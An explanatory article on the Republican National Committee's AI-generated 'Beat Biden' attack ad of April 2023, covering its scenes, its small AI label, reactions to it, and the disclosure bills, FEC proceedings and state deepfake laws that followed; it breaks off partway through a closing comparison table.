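# The Republican National Committee's AI-generated "Beat Biden" ad of April 2023

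## What did the ad show, and how was it made and labelled?

"Beat Biden" is a 30-second political video that the Republican National Committee (RNC), the national governing body of the US Republican Party, released online on 25 April 2023. It shows imagined disasters in a second term for President Joe Biden, a Democrat, who had announced that morning that he would run again in 2024. The RNC made all of the pictures with generative AI, software that creates new images, video, sound or text, usually from a written description, and disclosed this in a small on-screen notice. It was news at the time that a national party committee would do this, but such ads have since become ordinary. In the 2026 primaries, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), both sides of a Republican contest in Kentucky used AI-made scenes, and a candidate for governor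 of Georgia released an entirely AI-generated ad.

Biden had opened his campaign with a three-minute video titled "Freedom", as NewsNation's *Republican National Committee slams Biden in AI-generated ad* noted. The video used dozens of real clips and photographs, including pictures of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The RNC first responded with a written statement from its chair, Ronna McDaniel. It released the ad about an hour after Biden's video, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Republicans counter Biden’s reelection bid announcement with dystopian, AI-aided video*.

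Image generators, which produce a picture from a typed description, had become easy for the public to use only in the previous year. In the weeks before the ad, fake images of Donald Trump scuffling with police and of Pope Francis in a stylish puffer coat had gone viral, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated deepfakes are moving fast. Policymakers can't keep up* (2023). Quartz's *The RNC used AI in its video response to Biden's reelection announcement* quoted the man behind one set of Trump pictures, who said that simple prompts had been enough, such as "Donald Trump falling down while being arrested". Such pictures are deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered media that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. The tools open to the public could not quite produce a fully believable video deepfake, though they could already produce realistic audio, according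 to Vice's *AI Political Ads Are Here* that week.

### The thirty seconds

The ad opens on an election-night party where Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris celebrate winning in 2024. The caption, visible in the still published with Axios' *First look* (2023), reads "What if the weakest president we've ever had were re-elected." A narrator reports that Biden has won, and Anchorage Daily News also describes a strained Biden voice addressing "my fellow Americans".

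Four crises follow, each with an on-screen caption and invented news audio. Townhall's *RNC Slams Biden Re-Election Bid With First AI-Generated Video* gives the captions in full. "What if international tensions escalate?" accompanies an attack on Taiwan, as a newsreader announces that China invaded that morning. Washington Examiner (2023) has "rise" instead of "escalate", apparently by mistake, since other outlets agree with Townhall. "What if financial systems crumble?" accompanies boarded-up windows and long queues, as a voice reports that 500 regional banks have shut and the markets are in free fall.

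The next scene is "What if our border is gone?" The newsreader says a surge of 80,000 "illegals" the previous day overwhelmed border agents, and a mass of people crosses a river. The Daily Beast's *GOP Drops Dystopian AI Attack Ad After Biden’s 2024 Announcement* describes a crowd flowing over the Golden Gate Bridge at about this point, which may be the transition to the next scene, "What if crime worsens?", set in San Francisco. The voice-over says officials have closed the city because of crime and fentanyl. Three heavily armed soldiers stand in a dark street with lines of military vehicles behind them. Another image shows a man with dreadlocks and a mark on his forehead that The Mary Sue's *Every Single Shot in RNC’s Dystopian ‘Beat Biden’ Ad Was Entirely AI-Generated* interpreted as a gang sign. The last picture shows Biden at a desk. A voice asks who is in charge and says it "feels like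 the train is coming off the tracks".

McDaniel told Fox News that the ad was not a deepfake because the RNC was "sharing that up front", Deseret News reported. But a deepfake is usually defined as a realistic picture of a real person doing something they did not do, whether or not it is labelled. The victory party and the desk scene come close to that. Biden and Harris had celebrated no such win, though how realistic the scenes look is open to argument. The scenes in between show no politicians and attribute no words to anyone. PetaPixel's *Republicans Launch Entirely AI-Generated Ad Attacking President Biden* (2023) drew a similar distinction between using AI to picture a hypothetical and using it to make someone appear to say what they never said. Most of the ad falls into the first category.

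Reporters quickly spotted signs of fakery, mostly in the images of Biden and Harris. Engadget's *Republicans attack Biden with a fully AI-generated ad* describes the pair as having "far too many teeth" in the party scene. Deseret News noticed a campaign sign with the wrong logo and an unnatural close-up of Biden. TechYes' *Republicans respond to Biden reelection announcement with AI-generated attack ad* points out that his elbow does not quite meet the tabletop in the desk scene. Know Your Meme also noted his waxy skin and the occasional odd hand. The invented streets and crowds drew much less comment, though Vice compared the attack on Taiwan to a puppet set. That pattern makes sense, since people know what Biden looks like but have no original to compare with an imaginary row of failed banks. The reporters also knew before watching that the pictures were synthetic, so their success is weak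 evidence of what an ordinary viewer would have caught. Vice thought the images could pass for real at first but were recognizably fake on a second viewing.

### The label

Small white text in the upper left corner of the frame read "Built entirely with AI imagery". This is an AI label, a notice in or beside an ad saying that AI was used to make it. Michigan Public quoted the label without "entirely", the word that distinguishes this ad from one with a few synthetic shots.

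Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the label's lettering. Descriptions range from "quite small" in PetaPixel, which highlighted the words in pink on its screenshot, to "barely perceptible" in MediaPost. One of the main complaints about the ad was that this labelling was inadequate. The Daily Beast says the label appeared "throughout" the clip. Other accounts are consistent with that, since they attach the label to the images in general rather than to one shot, but none gives its time on screen.

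On YouTube, the RNC added a second notice, a caption under the video calling it an "AI-generated look into the country's possible future" if Biden won. That caption did not carry over when the video was shared elsewhere. The RNC's own Twitter post, which the Washington Examiner reproduced, began with "NIGHTMARE", repeated the line about the weakest president and did not mention AI, so the small white text was the only notice Twitter users had.

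No federal rule required the RNC to provide either notice. Brookings' *How AI will transform the 2024 elections* called the disclosure voluntary and noted that neither individuals nor organisations had to reveal their use of generative AI in a campaign video. Texas and California already had laws against deepfakes that targeted candidates. Federal law did require many political ads to carry a source disclaimer, the "paid for by" notice that identifies who paid and, where it applies, whether a candidate authorised the ad. That notice doesn't explain how the pictures were made. News reports often call the AI label on the RNC's video a "disclaimer" as well, which makes it easy to confuse the two.

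The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, sets rules for source disclaimers that are much more exact than any that governed the RNC's label. Under the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*, a disclaimer must be "clear and conspicuous", so it can't be hard to read or placed where a viewer could easily overlook it. On television, the written statement must stay up for at least four seconds and fill at least four per cent of the picture's height. In an online video, it must also be visible for at least four seconds, without the viewer having to click on anything.

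Whether the ad needed even a source disclaimer depends on how the RNC distributed it. The Federal Election Commission's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of ‘‘Public Communication’’* (2022) extended the agency's definition of a "public communication" to messages "placed for a fee" on someone else's website, app or advertising platform. The change took effect on 1 March 2023, eight weeks before the ad. A video that a party committee uploads to YouTube without paying for placement falls outside that wording. The committee's own website needs a disclaimer in any case.

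It is unclear whether the RNC ever paid to run the ad. An Associated Press story, published by KSL as *AI presents political peril for 2024 with threat to mislead voters*, calls it an "online ad", and the coverage mentions YouTube and Twitter but no television booking, paid promotion or view count. The size of the ad's audience is therefore unknown, as is the share who saw it in a news story that had already explained what it was.

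### What the RNC did not disclose

The committee disclosed that it had used AI but did not name the program. An RNC spokesman did not respond to a question about the image generator, Anchorage Daily News reported. The name that circulated afterwards, Midjourney, came from Sam Gregory, executive director of the human rights group Witness, who thought it was the likely one. His guess was reasonable, since Midjourney had been used to make the fake Trump and Pope pictures. Thalen's *‘The train is coming off the tracks’* presented it as a guess, and Vice's *Republican AI Ad Uses Cutting Edge Tech to Tell Age Old Lies* mentioned Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, another image generator, only as examples. The companies' own restrictions do little to identify the program. Midjourney refused to draw the Chinese president Xi Jinping and had banned the word "arrested" from prompts, but TechYes judged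 most of the ad's images generic enough to get past any system's filters.

Accounts also differ on what the software produced. An RNC source told Vice that the video clips were AI-generated and that humans had written the script, but Quartz described a series of photos, and TechYes a series of "stylistic images". If they were stills, an editor put them in order and added the captions and any movement. Brookings described a much more automatic process, in which the party "simply asked the tool" for a video about a dystopian second term. Brookings inferred this from how fast the ad came out, which is poor evidence. Biden's announcement followed months of speculation, and Engadget assumed the RNC had attack ads waiting, so even an ad released within the hour could have been made well in advance.

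It is even less clear how the audio was made. The National (2023) reported that AI had built both the images and the audio. Washington Free Beacon's *‘What If?’* attributed the closing line to "an AI voice", whereas Thalen attributed it to a fake news anchor. *U.S. Politics Goes Generative*, a commentary on the ad, describes voice actors reading the news reports. None of these accounts gives a basis for its claim. The National may have overextended the ad's label, since it applied the words "built entirely" to the audio too, while the label covers only "imagery". The YouTube caption is vaguer and could cover the whole ad. The safest reading is that AI made the images and people wrote the words, and that the origin of the voices is unsettled.

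This matters most for the opening "my fellow Americans". If the RNC cloned Biden's voice to say it, the line would itself be a small deepfake that the label did not cover. But the line could also have come from an impressionist or from a recording of one of the many real speeches in which Biden has used the phrase.

### Was it the first?

An RNC spokesperson told Axios that the ad was the first video the committee had made entirely with AI, and Engadget, The National and Thalen repeated roughly the same claim. Other outlets made broader claims. Vice called the ad the first of its kind from a major party "in history". Quartz said it was the first time an American party had "embraced AI in campaigning", which is wrong on any ordinary reading. Campaigns had used AI to find likely donors since at least 2020, according to Popular Science's *Why AI could be a big problem for the 2024 presidential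 election*, and Anchorage Daily News mentions fundraising pitches that already included AI-generated art.

The "in history" part of the claim is also weak when other countries are included, at least if altered or partly synthetic video counts. *U.S. Politics Goes Generative* lists two earlier cases. In 2022 both main candidates for president of South Korea released AI likenesses of themselves that answered voters' questions, and in 2020 an Indian party altered a video of its candidate so that his lips matched a translation of his speech. The RNC was also not the first to show a synthetic Biden in an invented future. Some weeks earlier the far-right commentator Jack Posobiec, who was not speaking for a party, had posted a fake video of Biden announcing a military draft.

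The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Enters the Political Arena* more carefully calls it the first national campaign advertisement made up of images "entirely generated" by AI. None of the earlier cases was a national advertisement made entirely of AI images, but no one has searched every campaign's output to confirm that this was the first. The advertising professor Michelle Nelson told Yoksoulian, in *How will generative artificial intelligence affect political advertising in 2024?*, that the ad's status as the first was "hard to prove". The National wrote only that it "may" be the first known case from a major political organisation. The evidence firmly supports only the RNC's own statement about itself and the observation that nobody has pointed to an earlier ad by a national US party committee in which every picture came from AI.

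## How did people react to the ad?

On the day the ad came out, people argued mostly about whether it was any good. Democrats called it a sign of weakness, and some Republican ad makers privately agreed. Researchers who study synthetic media worried more about whether it was honest and what other campaigns would now feel free to do.

### Was it any good?

The Democratic National Committee said that Republicans "had to make up images" because they could not argue with Biden's results. Its executive director, Sam Cornale, mocked the people behind the ad. He wrote in a Twitter post, quoted by NewsNation, that Republicans' "operative class" had been decimated and they had "no choice but to ask AI to help".

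The Hill's *RNC’s AI-generated Biden attack ad puzzles pundits, Democrats* reported similar reactions. Ben Wikler, chairman of the Wisconsin Democratic Party, pointed out that Biden's own launch video opened with real footage from the last days of Trump's presidency. Dan Pfeiffer, a former Obama aide, thought the RNC still had no argument against Biden that made sense outside "the MAGA media bubble". The White House said it was unaware of the video.

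MSNBC's *RNC accidentally makes an important point in new anti-Biden ad* gave a fuller version of the DNC's argument. On this view, "what if" questions suit an attack on a challenger, who has no record in the job, but Biden had been president for 27 months, and the RNC would have used his record if it had been frightening. The invented scenes may have been a poor choice, but they don't show that the party had nothing else. Nobody can film a second term that hasn't happened, and the RNC did have real material. The Hill noted that Biden's approval rating was in the low 40s, amid concern about the economy and the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

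Several Republicans who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Anchorage Daily News, thought the ad was a poor choice. One reacted with a face-palm emoji. Another liked the idea of bleak warnings about a second term but said that real footage would have been stronger. These comments deserve more weight than the DNC's because they came from the RNC's own side, but they are still only the professional hunches of a few people.

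One Republican strategist with no ties to the RNC told The Hill that the ad was effective, saying it played on fears about crime and the economy and won a lot of media attention because of the AI. According to The National, the strategist said the ad would frighten voters who did not notice the disclaimer, which would make its success depend on people missing the label. The National's paraphrase is the only source for this claim, as The Hill's article contains no such remark.

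Coverage in conservative outlets was generally friendlier. Townhall thought the video showed "how far the technology has come" and expected Republicans to use every available tool to paint Biden as a dangerous failure. The Washington Examiner promoted its story on Twitter as "pure NIGHTMARE FUEL", but the story was mostly about the danger of spreading false information. Seven weeks later, a columnist in PJ Media (2023) called the ad "otherwise effective" but thought the fuss over its AI images had overshadowed its message.

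On the left, The Nation's *The RNC's Embarrassing AI-Generated Attack Ad* called the ad a "slapdash montage" and criticized it scene by scene. It said the Taiwan scene ignored the war already under way in Ukraine, and the border scene ignored how many migrants Biden was deporting. It also said that no American official has the power to "close" a city, and that San Francisco has less violent crime than other cities of its size. The point about closing a city is a good one, but The Nation blamed the software for the mistake, while an RNC source had said that people wrote the script. The points about Biden's record are at best a partial answer to an ad about what he might do later.

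Almost everyone agreed that the use of AI drew attention. MSNBC's writer even conceded that the RNC was "probably delighted" with coverage like his. People disagreed about whether that attention helped. No published study appears to have measured the ad's effect on viewers' opinions of Biden or on their votes, so claims from either party about its persuasiveness are opinion.

The closest evidence does not concern this ad. A New York University experiment covered by Marketplace (2024) used ads for invented candidates in invented county races. In a late 2023 poll reported in NewsNation's *Most adults think AI will add to election misinformation in 2024*, 85% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats said it would be bad for presidential candidates to create false images or videos. The poll measured views of the practice, and people who disapprove of a technique can still be moved by it.

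### Could a labelled ad deceive?

Some outsiders agreed with McDaniel that the RNC had been open about using AI. Brookings said the committee deserved "kudos" for disclosing it voluntarily, but doubted that other campaigns would do the same. Nelson, the advertising professor, told Yoksoulian that the RNC was not hiding its use of AI. She called the ad an ordinary fear appeal, like the 1964 "Daisy" commercial, which showed a small girl counting petals and then a nuclear explosion.

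Imagining a terrible future under an opponent is an old political device that both sides use. Deseret News recalled that in 2016 the Boston Globe's opinion section printed a mock front page set during a Trump presidency, with headlines such as "Deportations to begin". Trump complained that it was made up, as the Globe had intended it to be.

An imagined future is a forecast of what could happen if Biden wins. Viewers may find it absurd or unfair, but they can't be wrong about what happened because nothing has happened yet. A deceptive deepfake is false from the moment it is published because it shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't, and viewers who believe it have the facts wrong.

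In a June 2023 ad, Ron DeSantis's campaign criticised Trump, his rival for the Republican nomination, for not firing Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known scientist during the pandemic. The ad mixed fake pictures of Trump hugging Fauci with real ones. PJ Media's columnist called the fake ones "arguably even more deceptive" than the RNC's images because the DeSantis campaign passed them off as pictures of the past.

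By this test, most of the RNC's ad was not deceptive, because it began with an election still 18 months away. Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Making Politics Easier, Cheaper and a Lot More Dangerous* (2023) called the scenarios "pretty obviously fictional", although the images looked real. Yvette Clarke, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, nevertheless said the ad was "going too far".

Some parts of the ad make it harder to tell what is real. It uses the likenesses of Biden and Harris, and it opens with a voice that sounds like Biden's. Its news reports are in the past tense, as if the events had already happened, so someone who overheard only the Taiwan scene could take it for a real bulletin. The AI label does little to prevent this, because it covers only how the RNC made the pictures, while the "what if" captions show that the events are imaginary.

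Matt O'Shaughnessy, a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in the Washington Post's report that the ad "walks a very fine line". He said it presented its scenes as hypothetical and followed "some responsible principles", but "the disclosure could have been more prominent". TechYes described a case where a small label would matter more. If the RNC had made an ad about Biden's age, with AI pictures of him in a wheelchair, viewers might well have taken them for real photographs. Such pictures could easily mislead people about Biden's current health, even in an ad about the future, whereas a picture of a failed bank in 2025 is much less likely to convince anyone that their bank has already failed.

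The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, goes further than O'Shaughnessy. Its entry says the ad's scenes purportedly "introduced false information into the political environment", even with the disclaimer. It is hard to see what was false, except perhaps the suggestion that these disasters were likely. Exaggerating the risk of electing an opponent is misleading in a sense, but campaigns did it long before AI.

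Lisa Schirch, a senior research fellow at the Toda Peace Institute, told the Washington Examiner that labels help people identify AI-made ads but do not undo the effect of fear-based imagery. She worried that leaders on both the left and the right were worsening polarisation with fear. If she is right, even a huge label would leave the main harm in place, because that harm doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. Researchers can test whether a warning cancels the influence of a fake, as they did in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. But her objection applies just as well to a frightening ad made with actors, so it is mainly an objection to fear appeals, which AI makes cheaper to produce.

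Real images might have been no more honest. The Nation described a Facebook ad from Trump's campaign, released the week after the RNC's, that accused Biden of presiding over "an America in decline". It showed a burning police car and migrants crossing water, but both photographs were taken in 2020, when Trump was president. That ad could more easily mislead viewers about what had happened under Biden than the RNC's ad, whose invented images were labelled.

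### The consultants' association

On 3 May 2023, eight days after the ad was released, the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a trade body with more than 1,600 members, condemned the use of deepfakes in campaigns. Its statement does not mention the ad or the RNC (AAPC, 2023).

Oprysko and Lippman (2023) noted in a Politico newsletter that the announcement followed the RNC's video. But Larry Huynh, a vice president of the association, denied that the policy was connected to any specific piece of content. The dates support him, because the board voted before the ad came out, at an annual conference that ran from 18 to 20 April according to AAPC's *2023 Pollie Awards & Conference*. The ad could still have influenced the timing or wording of the announcement, but there is no evidence that it did.

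The policy defines a deepfake as synthetic images, video or audio derived from a person's likeness or voice and "so near realistic that it is intended to lead voters to deceptive conclusions" about a candidate, party or issue. The association may sanction members who use deepfakes and bars those ads from its awards. A disclaimer does not excuse a deepfake because, in Huynh's view, the intent to lie to voters is still there.

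Oprysko and Lippman gave the RNC's label as an example of a disclaimer that would not protect a member. That comparison seems to have been their own, and it doesn't show that the ad broke the policy. Most of the ad's scenes show no real person. For the scenes that do, a critic would have to show that the RNC meant to deceive voters, which is difficult when the scene is a victory party at a future election. The label is some evidence that the RNC didn't mean to deceive anyone, though it wouldn't excuse the ad if it did.

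Huynh also said that the association did not oppose generative AI itself. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reported a later survey of consultants, in which 68% of Republican-aligned and 56% of Democratic-aligned respondents considered it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI and disclose it. Without disclosure, the figures fell to 20% and 11%. By that standard, many consultants would find the RNC's approach acceptable if they thought its label was adequate.

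### What other campaigns might learn from it

Gregory, the director of Witness, told the Washington Post that Republicans were "taking the lead from Jack Posobiec", whose fake video of Biden announcing a military draft had appeared on 27 February. His comparison is best understood as a remark about technique rather than a rebuke, since both videos presented an imagined Biden future in the form of news. In Daily Dot's *‘Legitimate use of deepfakes’* (2023), published in March, Gregory had defended Posobiec's video because it showed a hypothetical and was presented as one. He had also asked for visible labels on "news-like" deepfakes. Nobody has shown that the RNC got the idea from Posobiec.

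The spread of Posobiec's video is a better reason for concern. He appeared straight after the fake speech to explain that AI had made it, but according to Snopes his tweet did not mention this, and another account shared the clip as breaking news. Daily Dot reported that the tweet did disclose the AI, but Snopes quotes the tweet and is probably right. The Council on Foreign Relations used the clip to show how easily a disclosed fake can become misinformation as people share it. In April 2024 Posobiec himself posted a version that added a reference to a ground operation in Iran and drew 2.8 million views, according to EBU's *Video showing Biden ‘announcing’ compulsory military service is AI-generated*.

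The RNC's label was harder to remove than Posobiec's explanation, which came after the speech and could be cut by ending the clip early. The RNC put its notice inside the picture, so someone would have to crop or cover it, or reuse only the sound. Gregory told Thalen that campaigns needed strong ethical rules and that AI-made media needed a durable record of its origin, beyond a visible label.

Henry Ajder, an expert on synthetic media, acknowledged that the RNC had clearly labelled its video but called it a "concerning precedent" that could make deepfakes seem like "fair game" in campaigning. He most feared a realistic deepfake of a politician that opposing voters would believe and the rival party would endorse, knowingly or not.

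O'Shaughnessy agreed that the ad would help normalise synthetic media, especially as it came from a major party. But he didn't think it showed much about what the technology could do for a campaign. He thought AI was most useful where convincing pictures were otherwise unavailable, or where it allowed production on a larger scale or more personal delivery. The ad did not clearly fit either category and "could have been done without AI". The Taiwan scene is arguably an exception, since no footage of such an invasion exists, but film-makers could have staged it. If O'Shaughnessy is right, the ad mostly set a precedent for what a national party was willing to publish.

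Later ads fit Ajder's worry, though their timing alone can't show that the RNC's ad influenced them. The DeSantis campaign posted its fake pictures of Fauci only six weeks later. PJ Media's columnist was baffled that the campaign did this after seeing the criticism of the RNC.

Something closer to Ajder's biggest fear happened in October 2025, when the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. WYSO (2025) reported that it showed him grinning and repeating "Every day gets better for us" about a government shutdown. Schumer had said those words to a news site, as part of a longer quotation, but the footage was fake. By making a realistic deepfake of an opponent, the committee went further than endorsing one.

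An analysis of a Purdue University database, described in Tech Policy Press, found that only a fraction of the political deepfakes in circulation are deceptive, even during election periods.

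## What disclosure rules did the ad prompt, and what became of them?

The ad's one documented effect on lawmaking was a bill that Yvette Clarke introduced in the House of Representatives on 2 May 2023, a week after the RNC released the ad. The bill sought to require a notice on political ads containing AI-generated images or video. Clarke told the Washington Post that the ad had prompted the bill, according to The Hill's *House Democrat unveils legislation requiring disclosure of AI use in political ads*. In a later interview with Gizmodo, she said the RNC's depiction of Biden had shown her "that the weaponization was here". She acknowledged the RNC's "small disclosure" but expected that others "won't be as conscientious".

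Clarke had proposed mandatory watermarks on AI-made material in 2019, so the ad explains the timing of her bill better than her interest in the subject. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Cory Booker and Michael Bennet introduced a Senate version, S. 1596, on 15 May. Their announcement, *Bennet, Klobuchar, Booker Push to Regulate AI-Generated Content in Political Ads* (2023), does not name the RNC. Bennet said that political ads were already using AI tools, and he may have had "Beat Biden" in mind.

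### The REAL Political Ads Act

Clarke's bill, H.R. 3044, the *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023), would have required ads that already need a source disclaimer to also carry a statement about AI if they contained "an image or video footage" made in whole or in part by generative AI. This would have applied whether or not the image deceived anyone or showed a real person, so even an AI-made sunset behind a candidate would have needed the statement. A cloned voice over real footage would not have, because the requirement didn't cover sound. The bill nonetheless included instructions for reading the statement aloud in audio ads, which have no images.

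The statement had to be "clear and conspicuous", and the bill gave advertisers a safe harbour, a set of steps that would guarantee they had met this standard. To qualify, a video with sound would have to include the statement at the beginning or end, written on screen for at least four seconds and spoken for at least three, with letters at least as large as most of the other text in the ad. An advertiser who did less could still argue that the statement was clear enough.

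The FEC would have had 120 days after enactment to define AI-generated content, set criteria for identifying it and decide what the statement should contain. But the requirement would have applied to ads from 1 January 2024 whether or not the FEC had finished, so advertisers could have had to label AI content before the FEC had defined it.

*AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns, sparking big worries* reported in March 2026 that neither version had received a vote in its chamber. Partisanship was an obstacle from the start. Inside Political Law noted in August 2023 that no Republican had cosponsored either one.

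In 2024 Klobuchar introduced a narrower bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, with Lisa Murkowski, a Republican. It would require a disclaimer only when ads "use AI in a significant way", Murkowski said in *Murkowski, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Require Transparency in Political Ads*. Resizing a picture or editing its colours would not require one. The Senate Rules Committee approved the bill by nine votes to two, according to *Senate rules committee ai election safeguards bills*. Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, objected, raising concerns like her party's earlier ones about speech and government power, Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reported. This bill did not become law either.

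Nobody appears to have reintroduced Clarke's bill under its original name. The similarly named REAL Act, listed in Steptoe's (2026) tracker of AI bills, concerns publications by federal officials. The closest successor is the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026*, which Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It extends the disclosure requirement to audio and applies to content that AI has "substantially generated". The maximum penalty is $50,000 per ad, according to PRIA's bill-tracker summary, *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026*. According to Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026), Morelle has said that regulating AI in campaigns will "absolutely" be a priority for him, and House Democrats planned to push such legislation in 2027 if they won the chamber.

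### The petition to the FEC

On 16 May 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the FEC to declare that the law against fraudulent misrepresentation already covered deceptive deepfakes, a step that didn't need Congress. The relevant part of that law bars a candidate, or a candidate's employee or agent, from posing as speaking or acting "for or on behalf of" another candidate or party on a matter that damages them. A separate part bars anyone from doing something similar to raise money.

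The RNC's ad is at most indirectly connected to Public Citizen's *Petition for Rulemaking*. The petition never mentions the ad, and uses fakes of Biden, Morgan Freeman and Emma Watson as examples. It does mention legislation in Congress to require disclaimers on AI ads, and by then that legislation included Clarke's bill.

On 22 June the FEC's six commissioners split 3–3 on whether to ask for public comments, as Public Citizen (2023) recounted in a second petition on 13 July. Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, argued that the FEC had no power over such ads. The Democratic chair, Dara Lindenbaum, also doubted that it did, but voted to seek comments. In a letter from Senator Luján's office (2023), about 50 members of Congress, none of them Republicans, urged the agency to reconsider. On 10 August the commissioners voted unanimously to take comments, which did not commit them to writing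 a rule.

By this stage the RNC's ad had become a standard example. Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* (2023) used it to show that AI ads already existed, and PBS's *FEC moves toward potentially regulating AI deepfakes in campaign ads* described its scenes in a story about the August vote. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2023) included it in a list of examples for the commissioners, arguing that viewers might think the events had really happened. The ad helped people explain the issue, but that doesn't mean it caused the petitions.

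### The dispute over the fake Trump pictures

The DeSantis campaign's fake pictures of Trump hugging Fauci were a better test of the law because they came from a candidate's own campaign and showed a rival doing something he had not done, with no AI label.

The RNC discussed these pictures in its own comment to the FEC on 16 October 2023. It argued that the law forbids impersonation, not deception in general, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*. On that reading, the DeSantis campaign did nothing illegal as long as it did not pose as Trump or claim to act for his campaign. The Institute for Free Speech (2024) took a similar view. Its example of what the law does forbid was a damaging ad that Smith's campaign puts out under the name of Jones's campaign.

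Public Citizen (2023) had answered this argument five days earlier, in its comment of 11 October. It imagined Jones posting a deepfake of Smith saying that the sun revolves around the earth, and argued that Jones is then speaking "for" Smith because he has put words in Smith's mouth. In its view, a notice that Jones distributed the video doesn't help, since viewers will still think that Smith said it. Public Citizen accepted that the offence would not apply to an ad with a prominent notice that the video is fake.

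The RNC's reading fits the FEC's past decisions better. In 1993 the agency found no violation in a satirical mailer that attributed false statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified its real source. It did act against a Republican congressional campaign that mailed an attack on its Democratic opponent under the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats and named the true sender in very small print on the back flap of the envelope. Public Citizen still has a point about recordings. Readers of a false quotation in a mailer can see that it is an opponent's claim, but viewers of a convincing deepfake think they are watching the candidate speak.

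On 19 September 2024, after receiving more than 2,000 comments, the FEC's commissioners refused to start work on a new rule. In *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), they called the law "technology neutral" and said they would apply it case by case. They adopted an interpretive rule, which is guidance that does not bind campaigns, to confirm that fraudulent misrepresentation is an offence whatever technology someone uses. The rule does not settle whether a deepfake of an opponent counts as fraudulent misrepresentation, which Public Citizen had asked.

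The FEC's Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, had told the Washington Post much the same thing soon after the RNC released its ad. Nextgov's *New bill would add disclosure requirements for AI in political ads* quoted his remark that "the rules apply regardless of the medium". In his *Concurring Statement* in 2024, he argued that the FEC lacked both the authority and the expertise to go further, and that campaigns had so far made little use of AI. As evidence that the FEC did not yet have new powers, he listed bills that would grant them, including the REAL Political Ads Act, the only bill that the ad demonstrably prompted.

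Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, accepted that the law was limited but thought the FEC could have clarified how it would judge deepfakes and what difference a disclaimer would make. Public Citizen's co-president Robert Weissman criticized the draft more harshly in *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, accusing the agency of preparing to "punt on a simple request".

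### Broadcasters, platforms and states

In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, also proposed a rule requiring television and radio stations to announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated content. In a statement from her office (2024), Representative Clarke welcomed the plan but noted that it covered broadcast ads, while her own bill would cover online ones. The proposal seems never to have been adopted. In March 2026, The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that no federal regulation restricted AI in political messages.

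Google and Meta adopted their own rules sooner. From November 2023, Google required election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that depicted real or realistic-looking people or events. In early 2024, Meta began to require a similar declaration for political ads that contained deepfakes of real people or showed realistic events that had not happened. Both rules applied to paid advertising, so they did not cover an ordinary video that a party posted on its own account.

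States have done the most. Texas and California passed the first laws on election deepfakes in 2019, four years before the RNC's ad, and none of the accounts of the later laws credits the ad with prompting them. In March 2026, the Express Tribune reported that 28 states had laws on AI in political ads. Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test* reported 31 in July, and Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) reported about 29 in August. The last two counts probably differ because of what each tracker includes. Pluribus News relied on Public Citizen and Axios on the National Conference of State Legislatures.

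Most of these laws require a label. Louisiana's took effect on 1 August 2026 (Gallinaro, *Effective August 1st, creators of Louisiana political ads must provide disclosure*, 2026). Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata, the information stored with a video that viewers don't normally see (*AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, 2026). Minnesota forbids unauthorised deepfakes intended to hurt a candidate or influence an election, even if they are labelled (WashU Law, *Political Media*).

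Courts have been hardest on the broader laws. In October 2024 a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law against materially deceptive election content, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. The law allowed labeled parodies, but the judge objected that a label of the required size would have filled the whole screen. He struck the law down in 2025. His objection doesn't necessarily apply to smaller labels. The Express Tribune's report described the state laws as still "largely untested". California lawmakers were trying again to regulate AI campaign content in August 2026, according to The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026). State laws had not ended undisclosed AI ads by that September, Goldin reported in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

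In Congress, Democrats kept introducing bills through the 2026 campaign. The *AI Ads Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, would add AI to the offence of fraudulent misrepresentation. It would also apply the offence to people other than candidates and their agents and drop the requirement that the matter be "damaging", according to IANS's *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026).

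In October, Representative Shontel Brown of Ohio announced the Securing Elections from AI Deception Act, which would create a national label requirement, according to Targeted News Service. She had introduced a bill of the same name in 2024, but it expired without becoming law. The 2024 bill would have covered federal, state and local elections, with the Federal Trade Commission enforcing it, according to the Benton Institute's *Rep Shontel Brown Introduces Legislation to Protect Elections from AI Deception*.

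### Would any of these rules have covered "Beat Biden"?

Most of them would not have, even if they had been in force in April 2023. The table sets aside their start dates.

| Rule | Does it reach the RNC's online video? | Do imagined events count? | Was the label enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL Political Ads Act | Probably only if the RNC paid to place it | Yes, any AI image counts | Probably not |
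| Fraudulent misrepresentation, as the RNC reads it | No, the RNC is not a candidate or a candidate's agent | Not unless the RNC posed as Biden's side | Makes no difference |
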